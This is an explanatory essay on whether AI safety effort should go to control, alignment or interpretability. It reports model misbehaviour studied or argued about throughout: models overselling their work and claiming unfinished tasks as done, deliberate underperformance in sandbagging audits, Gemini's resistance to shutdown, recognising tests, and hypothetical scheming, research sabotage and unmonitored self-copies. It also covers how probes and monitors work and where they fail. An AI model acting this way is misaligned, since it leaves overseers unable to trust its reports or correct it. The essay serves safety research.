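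A model's internals could also help when people agree on what the model did but not why. If a model sabotaged safety research, its internals might show whether it did so deliberately or by mistake. Greenblatt thinks such evidence would play a minor or moderate role in persuading others.

Other uses of a detector don't require persuading everyone. Staff who believe it could quietly tighten the safeguards around a model, as long as this took little money or effort. Researchers could use a good detector to test ways of removing misalignment. A company could also commit in advance to act on a certain reading, perhaps through a binding contract between people who are more worried about misalignment and those who are less worried. This might avoid much of the problem of persuading people, because they would argue about the detector before anyone knew whose model it would flag.

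One reader shared Nanda's worry about training a model against its detector. Greenblatt's condition is that the detector must be robust enough to withstand this training, but nobody has shown that any deception probe is.

Another commenter doubted that the argument affects much current work, because probes and similar research don't depend on evidence that people can't check by looking at behaviour. Greenblatt replied that he often hears people propose using internals to get such evidence. In the discussion of *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, someone else agreed that the first convincing findings would have to be behavioural, but expected the two approaches to converge. On this view, researchers should keep developing tools for reading internals so that the tools are ready when clear misbehaviour appears.

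Another comment on *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* distinguishes persuading people from finding out the truth. A probe reading that would never persuade a board of directors can still help a careful researcher form correct beliefs. The same commenter combined Greenblatt's claim with Redwood's view that good behaviour can't rule out scheming, and found the result bleak. If behaviour can't show whether a model is scheming and nobody will believe other evidence, a company may not agree that it has a problem until the model does something drastic.

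The argument makes Greenblatt somewhat less excited about detecting misalignment from a model's internals. He asks researchers in the area to think about how people would eventually use their results, and would like them to aim for behavioural evidence, or for detectors that are reliable enough and need few enough resources to use while developing fixes.

### How much effort control should get

In a 2024 essay, Redwood Research said it wanted investment in control to be "at least similar to alignment". In a footnote, Greenblatt and Shlegeris imagine a company with two teams, one much more competent than the other. One team has to make the company's next models less likely to be scheming, and the other has to keep those models under control. If powerful AI were to arrive within eight years, they would put the better team on control, because they think the quality of control work makes more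 difference to the risk.

Shah objected in the discussion under Xu's post that this makes sense when a company is choosing a plan to carry out, but not when it is dividing up research. Greenblatt agreed that the footnote was confusingly worded, and said it applied to a company expecting dangerously powerful AI within about a year, not to research in the years before that. He added that when researchers start from a specific use and work backwards, the better team should still work on control rather than on making scheming less likely.

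Greenblatt guessed that black-box control should make up 20% of safety research in general and perhaps 30% of the safety work at AI companies, which would leave about 70% of the companies' safety work for everything else. These figures exclude some related work that he also wanted to encourage, including better tests of dangerous capabilities and efforts to make models more useful for alignment research.

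Xu proposed a larger shift, arguing that researchers should move from alignment to control until one more person would reduce the risk equally in either field. He guessed that his readers would reach that point when they were split about evenly between the two, so an alignment researcher reading his post had about a 45% chance of doing more good in control. The two figures are consistent if about 9% of his readers already worked on control.

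Xu compares a company that relies on alignment alone to a hedge fund that makes its office fun so that employees won't steal its trading strategies. The fund interviews people carefully to make sure they care about the job, but lets them take the strategies home on a USB stick. A sensible fund would look for loyal employees and also make theft difficult.

Similarly, he thinks developers should ask both how aligned a model is and how aligned it needs to be for the work they want from it. Better safeguards reduce how aligned it needs to be, so a company could get useful work from a model that is only partly aligned.

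The hedge fund analogy is a good argument for doing both, but it doesn't support any particular split. A fund could lock up its data and still spend most of its effort on hiring. Xu's case for an even split relies more on his claim that control is easier to make progress on. Companies and governments already know a lot about protecting secrets from their own staff. Control researchers can also assume a certain level of capability and work through what might happen, without first deciding what deception is or how likely it is. Established security professionals could judge their proposals, whereas Xu doubts that any comparable profession could vouch for an alignment proposal.

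John Wentworth replied that Xu had called control tractable and neglected but hadn't called it important. In Wentworth's view, work that doesn't address a bottleneck is nearly useless, and a thousand people who each have a small chance of solving a major bottleneck are usually worth more than a thousand making steady progress on something else. Xu answered that the reduction in risk from extra effort matters, not the size of the problem. He also doubted that anyone could reliably identify the bottlenecks in advance.

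In the last row of the table of later risks, later systems account for 18 of the 20 points of risk, so alignment research has to make scheming only 5% less likely to match control that halves the early risk. Wentworth could say that the effort should obviously go to alignment research. Xu could reply that a 5% cut should count for nothing in the plan if nobody knows how to achieve it. The size of the later risk is a good reason to look for a way to reduce it, but not to assume that there is one.

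Shah thought control deserved more effort, though he disagreed with how strongly Xu had put it. He thought few topics belonged clearly to one field. His examples were the theory of debate, which belongs to alignment, and taking away a model's internet access, which belongs to control. Many other topics could serve either purpose, including interpretability, capability evaluations, anomaly detection and models that criticise other models' work.

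Xu wanted more people to ask how research in this shared group could help even if it never produces an aligned AI. Greenblatt similarly suggested that people working on scalable oversight consider how it would be used for control and adjust their projects where they could. An interpretability researcher who accepts the case for control may therefore need to change their research question but not their field, for instance by testing whether a tool still works on a model built to defeat it.

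### How researchers are divided in practice

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* shows that interpretability was already one of the three largest areas of technical AI safety, by number of organisations and by staff. The other two were the safety of language models and a miscellaneous category that includes scalable oversight and resistance to attacks. Control wasn't among the three, though some control work may be counted under them. The analysis estimates that full-time staff in technical AI safety had been growing by 21% a year, and counts another 489 full-time staff at 45 organisations doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy.

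*I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, whose author appears in the comments as Alec, adjusts that analysis to estimate how many researchers work in each field. Alec estimates that of roughly 750 full-time researchers at established groups, about 40 work on control and 180 on something that broadly looks like alignment. Including independent researchers, fellowships and university groups raises the total to 1,500, with about 100 on control and 300 on alignment. These are rough personal estimates, and they depend heavily on how one classifies research that serves both aims.

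Still, they give an idea of how far apart the proposals are. Applied to the 750 researchers at established groups, the proposals would mean roughly this:

| Division | People on control | People on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Alec's estimate of the present | 40 | 180 |
| Xu's even split, applied to those 220 people | 110 | 110 |
| Greenblatt's 20%, in the discussion under Xu's post | 150, on black-box control only | No figure |
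| Redwood Research's 2024 proposal, if alignment stays the same size | At least about 180 | 180 |
| Alec's preferred ratio, if control stays the same size | 40 | 320 |

Alec wants about eight people on alignment for each one on control, mainly because Alec expects alignment methods to keep working on more capable models than control methods will. The extra people would come from other areas, such as interpretability. But Alec thinks the neglect of control is some reason to work on it, and doesn't think the present ratio of about four to one is a serious mistake.

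Redwood's proposal and Alec's would each require about 140 more people, in opposite fields. At 21% growth, 750 researchers would become about 910 in a year, so newcomers alone could fill either gap if nearly all of them chose the same field. That is unlikely, but advice to people entering AI safety could still change the balance quite quickly without anyone switching fields.

Several commenters on *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* preferred ratios closer to the present one. One suggested three or four people on alignment for each person on control, and another suggested two or three. The first pointed out that AI companies already want well-behaved models for commercial reasons, which makes it easier to recruit people for near-term alignment work but also means that an outsider adds less by joining. Alec replied that the eight-to-one ratio includes the companies'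 own researchers, so if they concentrate on alignment more heavily than that, people outside the companies should lean further towards control.

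## Objections to putting control first, and the replies

Alec would give control a smaller share of researchers but still thinks it reduces an important risk. But some critics argue that control does not reduce the largest danger, and others that it could add to the danger by making companies comfortable enough to keep building AI.

### Bad research from models that aren't scheming

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, published in early 2025, John Wentworth assumes that companies will build early transformative AI, at roughly human level, and later superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless researchers solve some hard alignment problems first. In his view, early models matter mainly because they might help to solve those problems. He accepts that early models might have a 2% to 20% chance of scheming successfully, but he thinks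 most of the total risk comes later, so he rejects the premise that stopping early models from scheming removes a large share of it.

In the failure he considers most typical, a company asks its early model how to align superintelligence and gets "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company can't safely test the answer by building a superintelligence, and its safety team has only worked on near-term models, so the team believes the answer and the company goes ahead. This can happen even if the model isn't hiding anything, because it may just have learned to produce clever arguments for whatever its users already believe. If the researchers ask it to attack its own proposal, it may give a reassuring argument with a subtle flaw, because such arguments are easier to find than a real solution.

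This objection also applies to interpretability. In one version of the story, a researcher examines the early model with clever tools and concludes that it isn't scheming. Even if that conclusion is correct, the model's research could still be wrong.

Wentworth doubts that the lessons of control research would carry over to superintelligence, though the research might still be useful if they did. He notes that control researchers mostly don't claim they would. He imagines a future model whose chain of thought is as long as the records of a whole society. People could read only a tiny fraction of it, and some part would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were aligned. The text might also be a poor guide to what the system does, much as a charity can discuss poverty constantly without reducing it.

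Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limits but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than about 20% of safety research. He thinks it is robustly good to stop early models from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale, and that sceptics should have to show why the world can ignore that problem. He also counts getting useful research out of scheming models as part of control. Redwood had mostly focused on sudden catastrophes because they are simpler to study.

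In his reply, Shlegeris defends putting some effort into control but doesn't answer Wentworth's main point, because he treats getting good research out of models that aren't scheming as a separate problem. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two of them had found their real disagreement but never debated it. He expects scheming by early models to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. One of Wentworth's reasons is that reading a model's chain of thought may keep working well enough. OpenAI has reported that Astra's written reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's, which is some evidence against this.

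One commenter supposed that the first stage goes wrong 10% of the time and the second 99% of the time, so that humanity gets through both 0.9% of the time. Spending a billion dollars on control would cut the first risk to 5% and raise the chance of survival to 0.95%. Spending it on alignment instead would cut the second risk to 98% and raise the chance of survival to 1.8%. The commenter chose these effects so that each billion roughly doubles the odds of surviving one stage, and concluded that both were well worth funding.

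But in this example alignment adds 18 times as much as control, which supports Wentworth's ranking. The gap depends on how likely the second stage is to go wrong. If it went wrong only 20% of the time, doubling the odds of success would cut that risk to about 11%. Alignment would then add eight percentage points to the chance of survival, and control would add four. The example also assumes the two fields are equally tractable, which Xu denies.

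### Evidence from a control researcher

In April 2026 Greenblatt reported problems much like the ones Wentworth had described. He wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. This happened mostly on large, difficult or hard-to-check tasks. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that included reproducing a published experiment, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted straight away that it hadn't.

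Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but the first copy's misleading write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded the models for looking successful on tasks that the graders couldn't check properly. He doesn't think they were sabotaging anything on purpose. He expects the problem to hurt safety research more than capabilities research, partly because commercial pressure will lead companies to fix the cases that matter most to customers.

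This is one researcher's experience with models he was pushing near their limits, and he says the problem would show up less in ordinary programming work. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. Research on aligning superintelligence is probably such a task.

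Some defenders of control answer Wentworth by proposing an easier goal for early models. In the discussion under his essay, one participant argued that these models don't have to solve the alignment of superintelligence, only help build successors that people can trust and that are capable enough to take over safety research. But Redwood Research says the successors would have to be very good at open-ended, conceptually confusing work that is hard to check. Greenblatt describes this as the kind of work where today's misalignment looks worst, so the easier goal doesn't avoid the problem.

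Early models could also help too little for reasons other than slop. A comment in *Anti slop interventions* points out that companies can build a superintelligence by trial and error but can't safely learn to align one that way, so they will probably be able to build one before they know how to align it. Early models might fail to close that gap because they give convincing wrong answers, scheme, or honestly say that they don't know.

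Wentworth's objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on control alone, but it applies to both camps as long as both are looking for schemers. Interpretability might do slightly better, since a probe might detect that a model has skipped part of a task if the model represents that fact, although Greenblatt got the same information by asking. But if the model has no record of an error because it can't tell good alignment research from bad, reading its internals won't reveal the error.

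### Containment as permission to keep building

In *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* (2024), Greenblatt debated a critic with a different worry, who feared that control would encourage companies to keep making their models more powerful. Control aims to get useful work out of models, and more capable models do more of it, so the people practising control would always have a reason to want the next model. The critic especially distrusted the idea that a company needs no plan for very powerful AI before building it, because it will be better placed to make one afterwards.

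One objection is that a company that can contain its models may not spend the time it gains on safety. It might use those models mainly to build stronger ones sooner, or use the new capabilities to resist a coordinated slowdown.

Greenblatt agreed with much of this. He thought companies should decide in advance what they want powerful models to do, and that it would be embarrassing not to. His examples included developing trustworthy successors, learning to control or align stronger models, and working with governments to prevent anyone from building stronger models for a long time. He said that seriously restricting the growth of models right away would probably be better, if it were politically possible.

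He accepted that control research could do net harm if companies used it to speed up capabilities work. But he saw this as a separate question from what a company should do once it has a dangerous model, since safeguards make that company safer. Keeping a model from escaping also doesn't obviously speed up capabilities research.

Some control research may even help safety research more than capabilities research, because it would prevent sabotage, and scheming models might sabotage safety research more. A commenter under Wentworth's essay questioned that assumption, since a scheming model might also want to slow capabilities research if it feared a stronger successor with different goals. The commenter later added that capabilities research has clearer measures of success, which would make poor work on it harder to hide. That is a better reason to expect safety research to suffer more, because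 it doesn't depend on guessing what a schemer wants.

Greenblatt partly shared his critic's fear. He was "pretty scared" of companies confusing control with alignment, and hoped that good processes, such as safety cases that outsiders enforce, would keep them vigilant.

This is the weakest part of his reply. Within a year, both he and Shlegeris had come to doubt that companies would make such cases, which makes the objection more serious. If they are right, nobody may check whether a company has turned a temporary safeguard into a reason to continue.

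### Could control remove useful warnings?

Jan Kulveit makes a stronger claim in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025). He thinks society already has many ways to resist a takeover by a single agent. In most cases where control would stop a misaligned model, he expects something else would have stopped it later, after a moderately large accident that frightened the public into acting. If control stops the model first, he expects the company to announce that its safety systems worked as designed, and little else to happen.

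He compares control to a dam that can hold back a ten-year flood but not a fifty-year one. People feel safe and build houses beside the river, so the fifty-year flood does more damage when it comes.

In the comments, Greenblatt took this concern seriously but doubted that it made control harmful overall. He would be surprised if the best way to get evidence of misalignment were to avoid looking for it. He also expected competent schemers to prefer plans that nobody would notice unless the company caught them, such as sabotaging research or secretly running unmonitored copies of themselves inside the company. Kulveit's argument applies best when a weak model escapes and causes obvious damage but has almost no chance of taking over, a combination Greenblatt thought unlikely.

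Kulveit replied that strange accidents happen anyway. He mentioned Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot persona that unsettled people outside the company. He also pointed out that fatal accidents led to public regulation of aviation, even where people in the industry already knew about the underlying problems. In his view, evidence that reaches only a company's safety team is worth much less than evidence the public can see.

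An invented example shows what they disagree about. Suppose later systems carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a visible accident would lead governments to halve it. If there is a 30% chance of such an accident without control, and control would prevent it with no public reaction, then control adds three percentage points to the later risk. If control also halves a 2% risk from early systems, it saves only one point, so it does more harm than good. But if the chance of a useful accident is only 5%, as someone with Greenblatt's view might think, control adds half a point and still saves one, so it is worth having.

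The attack on Hugging Face provided a real example. Greenblatt had said he didn't expect public accidents until it was too late, but this one came earlier and led OpenAI to pause some of its training. This favours Kulveit, but only modestly, because the pause was short and nobody has confirmed that the agents were scheming. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if its safeguards had stopped the agents before they reached another company.

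Even if Kulveit is right about how companies behave, leaving out the safeguards is a dangerous remedy. One commenter thought it naively evil to let the world walk into a medium-sized catastrophe, and Kulveit answered that he wasn't advising anyone to create accidents deliberately. Requiring companies to publish what their safeguards catch would address much of his worry at less risk. The reports would need enough detail to stop a company from describing an attempted takeover as a routine success.

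These worries also apply to interpretability. A company could treat a clean scan as permission to continue, and might relax even more than it would with control, because the scan would seem to show that the model is harmless. Another reader raised a similar concern in a comment on Wentworth's essay, and someone replied that it applied to alignment research too. Kulveit answers that some alignment methods may keep working on stronger models. Interpretability avoids his objection only if it produces such methods, and nobody yet knows whether it will.

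### Partial measures in place of a solution

Richard Ngo raised another objection in the comments on Google DeepMind's account of its pragmatic turn. He complained that large parts of AI safety no longer even try to solve misalignment. His examples included tests of dangerous capabilities, forecasts, frightening demonstrations, safety cases and some policy work. He thought much of this amounted to writing a persuasive memo for politicians.

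Ngo's list doesn't include control, but he connected the complaint to it by quoting Shlegeris, who had written that he mostly thought about fairly cheap measures for companies with a low safety budget. "Man, everyone sure seems to have given up," Ngo wrote. He saw pragmatic interpretability as another step in the same direction, though more principled than the work on his list.

Ngo denies that many partial measures will reliably add up to safety. Rohin Shah objected that many people think they can, and that most progress happens this way. He named control, monitoring of written reasoning and interpretability of reasoning models among the methods that could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, even if nobody could know in advance that they would succeed.

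Ngo then distinguished between work aimed mainly at political results, engineering to make models more aligned, and attempts to understand intelligence scientifically. He put Shah's examples mostly under engineering and wanted more science. One mark of scientific work, he said, is that people would know beforehand that it was going to work. He named only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him: mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to explain how networks compute their answers) and agent foundations (the theoretical study of goal-directed systems).

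Shah was surprised to learn that Ngo put the chance of disaster below 50%. Someone who thinks success and failure are both realistic possibilities should usually expect partial measures to matter. A measure that doubles the odds of success raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 1% chance only to about 2%. Ngo was less concerned about how much the work would help than about whether it would help or harm. He thinks engineering work can easily do harm, so depending on it means depending on luck. Shah accepted that any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but expected the work to reduce risk substantially on average.

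Shah's reply counters the charge that everyone has given up, since someone can work on partial measures expecting them to succeed. It doesn't meet Ngo's demand for assurance beforehand. The original form of control came closer to meeting that demand than his complaint suggests, because control evaluations are meant to provide assurance before a company relies on a model. But they can provide it only for models people can test, and Shlegeris gave up some of it when he moved towards measures that companies would actually adopt.

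Other critics have since extended the complaint. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* warns against alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, especially attempts to build automated alignment researchers. The warning is also relevant to control, because Redwood hopes to have controlled models do much of the safety research.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who judge interpretability by practical results have to compete with black-box methods that have less overhead. The projects that score well then survive, whether or not they explain anything. That is a drawback of the pragmatic approach, but without practical tests Google DeepMind's team would again struggle to tell whether its tools were useful.

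The objection favours only one kind of work discussed here, ambitious interpretability, which tries to understand how a model works even when nobody can yet name a use for that understanding. Ambitious interpretability hasn't met Ngo's standard either. The best argument for it is that it might eventually let people predict whether a method will work, which he thinks most of the field has stopped trying to do.

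### After a model is caught

Another objection is that catching a scheming model is not enough to build a plan on. None of the critics above makes quite this objection, but it follows from points both sides have made. If a company catches its model trying to sabotage research, someone still has to find out why the model did it and then produce a model that won't. Safeguards that work whatever a model's aims are don't reveal where those aims came from.

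The obvious response to a model's misbehavior is to train the model not to repeat it. In *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, Greenblatt's critic argued that such training could also teach a model to deceive people better. Greenblatt agreed that the training would probably have several effects at once. It might improve the model's goals, teach it what the company can detect, or just make it more cautious. Neither knew how large each effect would be.

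Greenblatt's solution was to train a monitor to report the behaviour and leave the model itself alone, at least until the company had a much better monitor. This avoids teaching the model what to hide, but the company still has the same misaligned model.

The company could instead change its training methods and start again. Redwood Research's 2026 essay also gives a reason for caution about this. Companies choose training methods that produce good behaviour in ordinary use. A schemer would do whatever scored well in training and behave well elsewhere, so this process could favour schemers over models that misbehave openly. Greenblatt thinks other kinds of model would pass too, and he says some training techniques might reduce the danger.

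Suppose the company tries 20 different repairs. Eight of them work. The other 12 leave the model scheming, but in six of those cases it now passes every behavioural test. Of the 14 models that look repaired, six (43%) are still scheming. If a tool that reads models' internals caught half of these hidden schemers and raised no false alarms, three of the 11 remaining models (27%) would be scheming. The tool would help less if the company kept retraining until the tool raised no alarm, as Nanda warned.

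Defenders of control can answer that investigating misalignment starts with catching models misbehaving. In his reply to Kulveit, Greenblatt hoped that companies could catch models often enough to "better understand and resolve" their misalignment. Investigators also don't always need to look inside a model. Greenblatt used only the models' behaviour and what he knew about training to trace the overselling he saw to poor grading, and Google DeepMind's team explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its chain of thought. A company can test such a diagnosis by correcting the suspected cause and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

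This is a good answer for models that aren't hiding anything. With a schemer, the behaviour might disappear because the repair worked or because the model learned to conceal it, and more behavioural tests may not show which happened. The objection therefore favours interpretability more clearly than Wentworth's or Kulveit's does. But it shows only that companies will need a way to tell a repaired model from one that has learned to hide the behaviour, and nobody has shown that current tools can do this with a real schemer.

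It also doesn't show that interpretability should come before control. A company can shut down a model it has caught misbehaving even if it doesn't understand the model, but if its safeguards catch nothing, it may never learn that it has a problem. The company needs that understanding when it wants to start using its models again, which could be quite soon if its competitors haven't stopped.

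## Where control uses interpretability tools

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers expect control to need their tools in only a few places. *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (December 2025) calls the field's comparative advantage in control "limited", for a reason much like Redwood's old exclusion rule. Researchers can test whether safeguards survive a deliberate attack by measuring only how good a model is at attacking them. If the safeguards include a probe, the result also depends on the model's internal representations, and the team knows of no robust way to measure end to end how much the probe helps.

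It makes exceptions for monitoring that takes little compute, for investigating behaviour that a monitor has flagged, and for models that sandbag. It also identifies a use for model internals in two problems that affect control indirectly: models that recognise tests, and written reasoning that may become unreadable to people.

Much control work doesn't require access to a model's internals. For example, if a model started a copy of itself outside the company's monitoring, nobody would be running a probe on that copy. *The Case for White Box Control* points out that records of the data centre's computing, storage and network use might still reveal it.

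### Screening everything cheaply

A company that wants a second model to read everything its main model reads and writes has to pay for all that reading. If the second model is about as capable as the first, the company's costs could double. A probe avoids most of this because the main model has already computed the activations. The only extra work is the probe's own small calculation, so the company can run it on everything and send the suspicious cases to a more expensive reviewer. The cost is then roughly:

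Total cost = cost of probe + (share passed on × cost of reviewing everything)

A hypothetical company spends $100,000 a day running research agents. Having a second model read all their work would cost another $50,000 a day. If a probe that costs $100 a day screens the work first and passes 4% of it to the second model, that model costs $2,000 a day. Monitoring then costs $2,100 a day in total, about a twenty-fourth of the $50,000.

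It also loses some safety, because the second model checks only the work that the probe passes on. If the second model catches 80% of the bad actions it checks, and the probe passes on 90% of bad actions, the two together catch 72%. The company could lower the probe's threshold so that it passes on 10% of all work and 98% of bad actions. Monitoring would then cost $5,100 and catch about 78%.

Most real measurements come from work on misuse, where companies try to stop people from getting dangerous help. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes on requests for help with biological weapons. A simple probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, and it needed almost no extra compute. Putting a probe in front of their most compute-intensive classifier cut total compute more than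 tenfold with little loss of accuracy. At some settings the pair did slightly better than that classifier alone, probably because the probe screened out some of its false alarms.

Anthropic has since built a version for its products. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its first system of this kind added 23.7% to computing costs, while the new one adds about 1%. In the new system, a probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, whose output is combined with a probe's. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic also found that the probe and the external classifier caught different things, which makes them useful together. Cunningham et al., in *Constitutional Classifiers++*,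 report that the system needs a fortieth of the computing used by an earlier design without the lightweight first stage.

Google runs probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) found that the best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Letting a probe decide the clear cases and a language model judge the rest, about 8%, produced fewer errors than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. OpenAI also added activation-based classifiers to its defences against cyber abuse when it released GPT-5.6.

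The Google researchers also report that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much, so the team redesigned the probes. The redesign only partly solved the problems of jailbreaks and long conversations, and it did little to stop attackers who adapted to the new probes.

For control, these results are much better evidence of the resources a probe needs than of its reliability. A dangerous request usually contains evidence of what the person wants, and companies can collect or invent thousands of examples. But a probe for scheming has to detect something the model produces by itself, and researchers have no confirmed examples to train it on. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda (2025) estimated a 60% chance that the simplest kind of probe would work, though Clymer had given him five seconds to answer.

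Apart from price, Google DeepMind thinks probes might have the advantage of catching a subtle plan that a weaker model would miss when reading a stronger model's work, because a probe reads the stronger model's own activations, which may contain the plan. Nobody has shown this with a model that was really scheming. Someone replying to *The Case for White Box Control* doubted that probes would be more reliable than weaker monitoring models on most tasks that matter, and recommended using both.

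Misuse probes could still make it easier to add monitors for control. Nanda pointed out that a control team has to persuade the engineers who maintain a company's main systems to add its monitors, and that these engineers will probably want a better reason than scheming. They now have one in misuse, and once their systems can run a probe for cyberattacks, adding another for sabotage should be a much smaller request.

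### Finding out why a model did something

A monitor can flag an action without explaining it. If a model adds a security flaw to the code that monitors it, the company needs to know whether the model was scheming or confused. A scheming model would justify raising the alarm and perhaps withdrawing the model, while a confused one might only need clearer instructions. Most of the events that Google's prototype monitor flagged were cases of confusion.

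Google DeepMind thinks interpretability is better suited to explaining why a model took a particular action than to certifying that the model is safe. An investigator can list a few possible explanations for the action, work out what each one predicts, and change the situation to see which prediction holds. This can succeed even if the tools explain only a small part of the network. To certify the whole model, the investigator would have to show that no hidden aim would affect its behaviour in any situation, including ones nobody has thought of.

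The team tried this approach on Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had reported that several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a version in which the model requests one problem at a time. On its third request, it receives a notice that requesting the next problem will shut the machine down. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it then requested the next problem straight away.

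| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance mention, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

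The 7% sounds worse than it is, because the strict definition counts it as a failure if the model saved its work first. The last three rows are more informative. If the model had been protecting itself, the threat of replacement should have made it resist more, and finishing the maths shouldn't have made it willing to stop. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in those three conditions, over 500 runs each.

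The researchers concluded that unclear instructions were the main cause. They didn't claim that they had ruled out a mild preference for survival or that their wording would work elsewhere. Palisade's clearer instructions had reduced the resistance without eliminating it, and they worked less well than Google's when the researchers tried them in their own version of the experiment. Gemini's reasoning also often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so the model may never have treated the threat as real.

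One commenter thought the explanation missed the point, because the model had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task and had acted on that reasoning until a clear instruction outweighed it. The commenter argued that the same reasoning could lead a more capable model to other harmful actions, and that developers can't write an instruction against each of them. One of the researchers replied that the model was protecting a particular task it had been given, which is no evidence of a general drive to survive. They agreed about what Gemini had done and why it stopped, but disagreed about what it implied for later models, and investigating one action can't settle that, however good the tools are.

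The result came from reading the chain of thought and rewording the instructions, without using activations. It is a good example of how to investigate a flagged action, but weak evidence that such an investigation requires examining the model's internals.

Internals are also hard to use on models that reason at length. A network with about 50 layers can perform roughly 100 sequential steps of computation to produce each piece of text, or about 100,000 steps over 1,000 pieces. Most interpretability tools study a single pass through the layers, and it's often unclear which of the thousand passes contained the decision. Google DeepMind is more hopeful about methods that treat each sentence the model writes as a step. Researchers can have the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often it reaches the same result. A large difference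 suggests that the sentence mattered.

The team would eventually like AI agents to do these investigations, as a stage between the cheap monitors and human reviewers. Suppose monitors flag 1,000 actions a month, 10 of them deliberate. If an agent identified six of the 10 and misclassified 2% of the rest as deliberate, people would have about 26 cases to examine instead of 1,000. The agent would also miss four deliberate actions, so the company would still want people to check some of the cases it had cleared. The agents might collude with the model they were investigating, but the team guesses that companies can manage this risk by using weaker, more trusted models for this narrow work.

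### Models that hold back

Probes seemed well suited to detecting sandbagging, since a deliberate mistake and an honest one can look the same in a model's output. In UK AISI's early experiments, researchers told two of Meta's Llama models to underperform. Deception probes detected this extremely well in the smaller model on simple tasks, where a monitor that read the model's output struggled. Both methods did worse with the larger model and with a longer coding task, partly because more honest mistakes made the deliberate ones harder to identify.

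The institute then set up a harder test with the safety research group FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose in some tests. A second team had to work out which ones. It had 160 hours of working time to study the models' answers and activations, then another 80 hours in which it could also train them.

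The investigators judged only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging. In the second phase they found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

The black-box methods did worst. The team read transcripts, by hand and with automated tools, and tried prompts designed to get the models to reveal what they could do. None of this reliably separated the sandbagging models from the others, which often looked suspicious.

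Probes did better, but the investigators didn't know how far to trust them. A deception probe gave the right signal for one sandbagging model on many of the tests, but it failed completely on the other, according to a forum summary with the same title as the study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. It also raised false alarms on models that weren't sandbagging. After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and probes trained specifically on sandbagging. Both showed some promise, but by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging.

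Training worked best, and training on a single correct answer from the test was enough to restore every sandbagging model's full ability. It was less dependable for identifying sandbaggers, because some models that weren't sandbagging improved too.

That weakness matters less for control than it might seem, because a control evaluation has to establish what a model can do. A company could train every model this way and use the higher score without determining which models had been holding back. The result supports Redwood's answer to sandbagging, which is to train the model on the task. Training a model on correct answers doesn't require understanding its internals, although the study classifies training separately from black-box methods.

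There are several reasons not to rely on it too much. The tests had clear right answers, whereas it is hard to write a perfect example of an open-ended task such as a research project. The red team had also trained the models directly to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that this may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. A model that reasoned about when to underperform might be easier to detect, since its reasoning could reveal the sandbagging, or it might resist the training. The study used one base model and one team of investigators, so it can't provide a general success rate.

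Detecting sandbagging would be useful even if training always restored a model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains that a sandbagging model may be deceptive in other ways, and that a company that trained away the sandbagging might never find this out. Outside testers also often lack permission to train a company's model. Probes don't entirely solve this problem, because they require access to the model's activations, which companies often withhold too.

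### Tests that a model recognises

Developers can make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognise them. Google DeepMind expects this to help for a while, then fail as models get better at noticing the remaining clues. Developers can also leave the test unchanged and use steering, which intervenes on the model's internals to suppress its awareness of being tested. In the best-known example, Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% under steering.

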